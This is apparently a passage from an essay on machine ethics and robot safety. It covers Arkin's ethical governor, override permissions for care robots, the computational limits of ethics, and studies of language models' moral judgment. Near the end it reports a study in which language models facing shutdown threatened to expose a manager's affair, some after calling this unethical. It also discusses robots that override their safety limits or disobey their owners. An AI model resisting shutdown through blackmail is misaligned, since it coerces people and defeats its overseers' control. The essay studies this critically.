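Arkin's ethical governor has a narrower function than Winfield's robot. It checks each attack that the rest of a weapon's software proposes and allows only those that pass, but it doesn't look for good things to do.

Sharkey describes the checks. The governor blocks any attack that would break the laws of war, as its designers have represented them in the software, or that the mission's rules of engagement do not call for. It also compares the expected civilian harm with a table of how much harm is acceptable for a target of that military importance. Suppose, as an invented example, that the table sets a limit of no civilian deaths for a minor target and two for a major one. If the software estimates one civilian death, the governor will block an attack on the minor target and allow one on the major target.

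Arkin tested the governor only in simulation, using a program called MissionLab. In the test scenarios, the governor kept harm to civilians within the levels the military had set. This is evidence that the software applied its table correctly, but not that a real weapon could tell a civilian from a soldier or that the levels in the table were right.

Andreas Matthias raised several objections to the governor in 2011. One is that its rules need interpretation. Soldiers in Kosovo could open fire on someone who was "about to commit an act which endangers life" if there was no other way to prevent it, and applying that rule means judging what a stranger intends. Another is that the military can adjust or overrule the governor when it considers the need great enough, so Matthias would call it an ethical adviser. In the invented example, a commander could get his attack approved by reclassifying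 the minor target as a major one.

Matthias's deepest objection is that the governor, unlike a soldier, cannot refuse an immoral order. It runs its program and cannot question the people who wrote it. He regards the autonomy to refuse and question as a key ingredient of moral agency.

The objection counts against calling the governor a moral agent, but it is less clear how it affects safety. A weapon that could refuse to carry out a massacre would protect civilians from a bad commander, but if it could also attack based on its own conclusions, it would endanger them whenever those conclusions were wrong. Designers can separate the two powers by letting a machine veto attacks but never start them. If a machine with only a veto judges badly, it will mostly cause missed attacks, which can still lead to deaths if soldiers are relying on the weapon for protection. Winfield's robot has the more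 dangerous power, because it can drive at someone based on its own prediction.

### Why good judgment is not enough

Human drivers, unlike Waymo's cars, are full moral agents, yet Teoh and colleagues found that the humans had far more injury crashes per mile. Few of the drivers who crashed can have believed it was right to hit people. Some were tired, drunk or looking at a phone, and many of those would have agreed that they should not drive that way.

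Governments make roads safer by requiring licences and seat belts, setting speed limits and punishing drink-driving, rather than by relying on drivers to be more moral. Hospitals give hoists even to conscientious nurses, who can still hurt their backs and injure patients when lifting. A robot that reasoned as well as a nurse would need the same kinds of safeguards, along with brakes that lock when the power fails.

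Moral judgment can also reduce safety if it allows the robot to override its own limits. Winfield's rule is designed to let the robot collide with a person to save her. If H had been about to turn away from the hole on its own, the collision would have been pointless.

An invented example shows how often such mistakes could occur. Suppose a lifting robot may exceed its force limit whenever it judges that the patient would otherwise fall. In a million lifts, ten patients are really about to fall, and the robot recognises all ten. It also judges 99.9% of ordinary lifts correctly, so it wrongly exceeds the limit about 1,000 times. For every patient it saves from a fall, it grips about 100 others too hard. The permission makes patients safer only if a fall does more than about 100 times as much harm as an excessive grip. If the robot raised only one false alarm in every 100,000 ordinary lifts,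 it would exceed the limit wrongly about as often as rightly.

The calculation depends on emergencies being rare, as they are in most places where people want robots. It supports Poulsen's view that a care robot's moral decisions should never override its safety limits. But a robot that may never exceed its force limit will let those ten patients fall. Engineers can reduce the number of falls by setting a different limit for a patient who is slipping, but they then have to foresee and test that case as they would any other safety function.

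### Ethics without the freedom to act badly

In the paper by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons and Rosas answer part of this worry by denying that a moral machine needs the freedom that makes people dangerous. The Andersons don't want their robots to be able to act unethically, so they see it as an advantage that the robots are not full ethical agents.

Rosas thinks people usually know the moral rules and break them out of selfishness, or to favour relatives and allies. He argues that designers could give a machine the rules without these temptations, and that it would then have what Kant calls a "holy will", one that follows the moral law necessarily and without struggle. Rosas accepts that people would still call some of its decisions unethical, because they disagree about how to resolve dilemmas. He would not equate these decisions with breaking a rule for one's own benefit.

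The absence of selfish motives removes only one cause of harm. Robot A had no selfish motive and still saved nobody in 14 of 33 runs. A machine with a holy will could misjudge who was in danger, or apply a good principle to a case it did not fit. The shell game shows that the guarantee would last only as long as nobody changed the program.

It is doubtful whether a machine that could do no wrong would be a moral agent. Aeon's *Raising Good Robots* explains that Kant thought God and the angels were rational agents but did not need moral rules, because they could do no wrong. He thought morality exists to guide rational agents who can choose badly. The machine might also not count as a moral agent on Himma's account, which requires free choice. It would more easily qualify as one of Moor's explicit ethical agents, which do not need free will.

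Matthias's demand for the power to refuse does not rule it out either, because a machine that could never refuse to be moral might still often refuse orders. Such a care robot could refuse an order to hide a resident's fall from her family. Its owners would have to accept that it sometimes disobeyed them, and they would want strong evidence that it did so only when it should.

### Whether a machine could work out the right answer in time

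Even a machine with perfect motives has to calculate what to do. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024), the philosopher Jakob Stenseke examines how much computation it takes to apply ethical theories based on consequences, on duties and rules, and on virtues. Most of the problems that arise in applying them are intractable, meaning that as a problem gets larger, the work needed for an exact answer grows too fast for any realistic computer.

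Robot A's software shows how quickly the computation grows as a robot looks further ahead. It compared 30 possible moves in half a second. At that speed, simulating all 900 sequences of two moves would have taken 15 seconds, and sequences of three moves would have taken seven and a half minutes, long after everyone had reached the hole. A computer 30 times faster would let the robot look only one move further ahead in the same time. In the real world, the robot would also have to deal with uncertainty and with people who respond to what it does.

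Good software avoids most of this work by ignoring unpromising options, and people manage with habits and rules of thumb. Stenseke's results therefore do not show that moral machines are impossible. A robot can be safe without finding the best action, as long as the action it takes carries an acceptable risk. The results give reason to doubt any promise that a machine will always find the right answer. They also suggest that a moral robot with little time to decide would rely on simple rules, much like a robot with no moral reasoning.

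### Correct verdicts and reliable conduct

Language models have made it much easier to build a machine that gives sensible answers to moral questions. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues asked Americans to compare advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from The Ethicist, a column in the *New York Times*. The participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. These ratings measure how the advice seems to readers, who may be responding partly to a fluent and considerate style.

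Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gave models and people the same dilemmas and found that the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than the people did. Most models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question without changing the situation. A robot with the first bias might not try to save someone from drowning. The second bias is a failure to respond to reasons, because the wording of a question doesn't justify letting someone come to harm.

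In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard written cases, which make the morally important facts obvious, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. When the researchers buried those facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse. A robot in a kitchen faces the harder test, because nothing in the room marks the lemonade bottle as more important than the tea towels.

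These models are old, and newer ones may have overcome some of the weaknesses. But a better score would not show why a model gave the right answers. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, distinguish giving appropriate answers from giving them for the reasons that make them appropriate. A model might imitate moral reasoning from its training data and fail on new cases that are only superficially similar to familiar ones. This matters for safety because a general-purpose robot will keep encountering new cases.

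A system can also judge correctly that an action is wrong and still take it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with the AI company Anthropic, put 16 language models in control of email in simulated companies. In one scenario, the emails showed that a manager planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him, and some did so after writing in their reasoning that this was unethical. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would behave this way in ordinary use.

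A robot has more ways to fail to act on a good verdict, because its model must also see the scene correctly and turn the verdict into a movement. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* found such failures with refusals. A hospital would therefore learn more about a lifting robot by supervising a thousand lifts than by asking it a thousand questions about how to treat patients.
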